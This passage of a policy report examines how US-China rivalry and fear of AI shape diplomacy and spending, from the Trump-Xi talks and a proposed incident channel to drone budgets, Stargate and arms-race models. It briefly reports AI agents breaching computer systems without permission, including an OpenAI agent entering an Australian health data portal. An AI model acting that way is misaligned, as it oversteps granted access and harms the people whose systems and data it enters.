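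A country that is behind in chips has an obvious interest in calling AI a shared danger, especially if it can argue that export controls make that danger harder to address. Beijing's security assessments of generative AI are only weak evidence that its stated concern about losing control of AI is sincere, because the Communist Party would probably want the assessments for political reasons anyway.

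The follow-up meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. He also warned against illusions about their differences. At the meeting, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

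The next day Bessent revealed what he called an important agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes it, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Bessent's wording is vague. A drone strike that kills a dozen people might not count as major. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved, but has hardly made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. A rule that made people think carefully before each decision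 would slow both armies, giving them a reason to interpret it loosely. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but it is easier to tell whether a decision concerns a nuclear weapon than whether an operation is major.

Trump has been willing to talk about accidents but not about joint rules. Four days after the September announcement, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

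The incident channel may be the most useful part of the arrangement. It resembles the back channel that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted in place before a crisis. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Agents that broke into a Chinese company's systems, read some files and left would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's.

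Each government must also learn of an incident before it can warn the other. Triolo says both would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The programme in the House defence bill would cover only the Pentagon's systems, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and Clayton's group is reviewing the reporting system. OpenAI missed early signs of what its agents were doing in June. For now, a warning to Beijing might depend on how quickly a company noticed the problem and whether it chose to tell anyone.

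A channel between two countries also leaves out other countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and the arrangement would not have required anyone to notify Australia.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side worries about what it would reveal in talks. Talks could still help both governments understand the risks, and they would be more likely to continue through a bad year in relations if neither side had to show its best models to take part.

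### What voters and experts are afraid of

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. The poll result doesn't show which danger they had in mind. A voter whose electricity bill rose after a data centre opened nearby could have given the same answer as one who expected human extinction. Khaleej Times reports that lawmakers face pressure from voters who fear that AI will take jobs and upend society, a concern separate from both of the rivalries that strategists argue about.

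Asking people to rank AI beside China or Russia as a threat would come closer, but the answers would overlap, since someone might put China first because of what it could do with AI. A more useful poll would ask what people want when their fear of AI conflicts with their fear of China. People may answer "Should the United States slow AI down?" quite differently from "Should it slow down even if China does not?", and politicians can quote whichever result supports their position.

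In May 2023, leading researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rival governments have sometimes managed those dangers together, so the comparison suits people who want cooperation, whereas the Senate appropriators' list of four hostile states suits those who want weapons.

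The new Congress first has to decide who will handle AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. If they succeed, an armed services committee will probably hear mostly about China and a commerce committee mostly about companies, and it will be less clear which committee should ask about AI agents that act for themselves.

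## How the framings shape public and private investment

Officials who ask congressional committees for money have to justify their requests, so if the language of rivalry affects investment, the effect should appear first in public budgets. Companies can use the same language, but their investors mostly want to hear about revenue.

### A Manhattan Project without a budget

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, has made the boldest attempt to use rivalry with China to secure AI funding. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The report defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people would call superintelligence.

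The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI supplies to get a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges a supplier to fill the government's order before its other orders. All 12 approved the report. They named no sum, and Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that they gave no specific investment strategies.

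Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). When asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, instead of waiting for intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This assumption is sensible for emergency planning but a poor basis for a budget, because no evidence could count against it.

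Congress did not create the programme. A year later, the public part of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) omitted it, although one recommendation on technology is secret. The commissioners instead asked for a government-owned factory that could quickly switch between kinds of drone, and for a task force on autonomous systems, including humanoid robots. They were still worried about China, but their focus had shifted from its progress towards AGI to its factories, which are easier to count.

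Private spending may be one reason the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI faded. The original cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Four American companies together planned to spend more than 20 times that in 2026 alone, so a federal programme would have added little unless it also took charge of the work.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump revived the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025 in an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that America was in a race for global technology dominance and needed an effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. Officials also compared the mission to the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

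The order is for a science project in which the Energy Department will connect its supercomputers, federal research data and AI agents on one platform, and use them on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. It specifies no amount of funding and makes the work "subject to available appropriations". The following month, the department announced a little over $320 million for the project, about 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

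Someone with no interest in China could support all of this. The order calls for AI agents that automate research and for laboratories where AI directs the experiments. Its security rules are about keeping outsiders away from the data and models, and someone who feared AI itself would notice that none of them deals with an agent that exceeds its instructions.

### What the Pentagon wants to spend on drones

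The defence budget contains much larger sums. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and the logistics to support them. It requested another $21 billion for munitions, defences against drones, and advanced systems such as aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) notes that the first sum alone would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets, ahead of Ukraine's and Israel's.

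The increase is smaller than the headlines suggested. They reported that one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would go from $225.9 million to more than $54 billion, a rise of over 24,000%. But the request gathers all the department's unmanned efforts under that office, including training and maintenance, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) gives the breakdown:

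| Part of the $53.6 billion | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Autonomy that lets systems work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, a total of $16.5 billion. The new request is about four and a half times as large counting everything, including the additional $21 billion, and a little more than twice as large counting only the unmanned systems, autonomy and drone defences in the table. According to the Association of Defense Communities' *Proposed Budget Provides $54 Billion to Drone Development* (2026), the office could take up to five years to spend its money, which would be under $11 billion a year if spread evenly.

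Officials justified the request mainly by what drones had done in Ukraine. China is a less direct reason, since the office absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Fear of AI does not explain any of this. If anything, the money would help give AI physical force, which is what it most lacks as a power.

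Congress has not agreed to provide the money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that he wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems from a $350 billion reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. This may overlap with the $53.6 billion, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. The House had offered $60 billion for all defence purposes, mostly munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had not acted, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending panel, had already called another such bill "not an option". The Democrats' victory in November presumably makes one even less likely.

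*Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the bill the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. His statement is better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than the request, because the department can ask for more of everything without choosing between weapons.

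### Safety and resilience

People who see AI itself as the rival would spend public money on research on how to control it, on organizations that test it, and on infrastructure that keeps working after an attack. Governments do pay for these things, but in much smaller amounts.

In fiscal 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That autumn the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so rivalry with China can also be a reason to fund testing. AISI, the center's British counterpart, has reported funding of £66 million a year.

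The Pentagon's request for drones is more than 5,000 times the American institute's $10 million budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because testing software needs no factories, and AI companies and philanthropists also pay for safety research. But Congress could multiply the institute's budget by a hundred for less than 2% of the drone request.

Resilience should be easier to fund, since it helps whether the attacker is China, a criminal or an AI. Congress set aside $1 billion over four years, from fiscal 2022, for state and local cybersecurity. But CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), which tracks the recommendations a congressional commission on cyberspace made in March 2020, found that the share the government had fully implemented fell from 47.6% in 2024 to 35.4% in 2025. According to the report, lapsed contracts and weaker liability protections had also strained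 trust between the government and the companies that run infrastructure.

Resilience, which all three camps could support, has done worse than drones, which mainly serve the state-rivalry view. This may be partly because its supporters can't point to a single opponent. It also has fewer contractors lobbying for it.

### Stargate and the $725 billion

In January 2025 Trump, alongside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, announced Stargate, a company that would build data centres for OpenAI. It intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI said the project would secure American leadership in AI and help protect the national security of America and its allies.

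The money was private, however, and the plan predated the ceremony. The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a $100 billion supercomputer, also called Stargate. Construction at the first site, in Texas, began before Trump took office. He gave the project a national purpose and promised to help with electricity, but the companies already had their own reasons to build it.

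Spending across the industry is larger still. After first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so not all of the money is for AI.

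| Spending | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI programme that USCC proposed | No sum named | Proposed in 2024 | Not created |
| Genesis Mission | Just over $320 million | Announced December 2025 | Public, first investments |
| Pentagon drones and autonomy | $53.6 billion | Fiscal 2027 request | Not approved |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024 | Public, approved |
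| State and local cybersecurity | $1 billion | Four years from fiscal 2022 | Public, approved |
| Stargate | $500 billion | Four years from 2025 | Private, announced |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | 2026 | Private, later raised |

### What companies tell their investors

Executives talk mostly about customers when they explain this spending to shareholders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in February 2026 that the company was earning money from new AI capacity as fast as it could install it. Microsoft reported in January that customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of business it had not yet delivered.

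About 45% of that $625 billion came from OpenAI, though, and OpenAI relies on investors to help pay its bills. Part of what looks like demand is therefore a bet that AI will become far more capable and that people will pay for it. This makes it harder to show that talk of rivalry causes investment. A belief that AI will soon be very powerful would alarm strategists and encourage investors, so alarm and spending could rise together even if neither affected the other.

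Rivalry with China has also cost the companies money. In 2025 Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made for China and could no longer sell there without a licence. The government also helps the companies through the AI Action Plan, which seeks faster permits and more electricity for data centres. That may affect where and how quickly companies build. But Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already spent more than $200 billion between them in 2024, before the plan or Stargate existed.

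A clearer test of whether rivalry drives investment would be an investment that customers won't pay for, and one may be coming. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and adapt. It found that American businesses use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive alternative at that price. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". If Congress paid companies to release open models that they would otherwise consider unprofitable, rivalry would be the reason for the investment.

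The committee chairmen compare the situation to the one with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Congressional investigators warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later spent billions to remove it.

### A forecast that became a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, made both a strategic argument and a financial one. He expected that AI would be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade, and that national security forces "not seen in half a century" would be unleashed before then, as quoted in The Free Press. He thought the US government would take over the most important work by 2027 or 2028, and that democracies had to stay ahead of China.

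He also forecast that investors would put trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power stations if each generation of AI needed much more computing power than the last and AI revenue grew fast enough to pay for it. His estimate of roughly $500 billion in worldwide AI investment in 2026 seemed extravagant at the time but now looks low.

He was already starting an investment firm that shares the essays' name when they came out. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It bought shares in companies that make chips, supply power and build infrastructure, and it had a stake in Anthropic. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe.

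Aschenbrenner's fund shows that a strategic forecast can attract capital, but its returns support only part of his forecast. A chip maker's shares rise if companies buy more chips, whether those companies are competing with China, competing with each other or automating customer service. The government has not taken over AGI research, and the fund's returns did not depend on it doing so. An investor could have rejected everything Aschenbrenner wrote about China and still made money by acting on his chapter about data centres.

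He also profits if others believe him, since a government that raced to build AGI would buy what his companies sell. He has had this financial interest since the essays, so they deserve the same scrutiny as a company's warnings.

### Does the spending enlarge the threat?

Critics fear that spending justified by a threat will enlarge it, because the other side will spend more in response. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson put this into equations between the world wars. In a simple version, two countries each spend $100 billion for reasons of their own, plus 50 cents for every dollar the other spends. Each country's total is then

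*S* = 100 + 0.5 × (the other's *S*)

which settles at $200 billion each.

| | Country A spends | Country B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither responds to the other | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Both respond | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Only B responds | $100 billion | $150 billion |

When both respond, they spend twice as much and neither gains on the other. If each added 90 cents instead of 50, they would end up at $1 trillion each, and if each added a full dollar, their spending would grow without limit. But if only A holds back, it falls $50 billion behind, and supporters of racing cite this risk in reply. Randall Schriver, USCC's vice chair in early 2025, told Axios that he would worry more about being "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead" than about light regulation.

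The effect of a $50 billion gap depends on what the money buys. In drones, it could decide a battle. In AI models, it may not last, because rivals copy each other's results. Spending on AI models also carries a danger that Richardson's model leaves out. If more money leads to hastier work on systems that nobody can control, each side becomes less safe even if the other does nothing. Abiri similarly argues that when countries deregulate to gain an advantage, they all become more vulnerable. The argument is weaker for spending, because governments can also spend money on protection, such as backup systems for hospitals, which gives Beijing little reason to respond.

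The evidence of this feedback is stronger between companies than between governments. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. If every company reasons this way, each one's data centres give the others a reason to build more, and a treaty between the United States and China would not stop them unless it also bound the companies.
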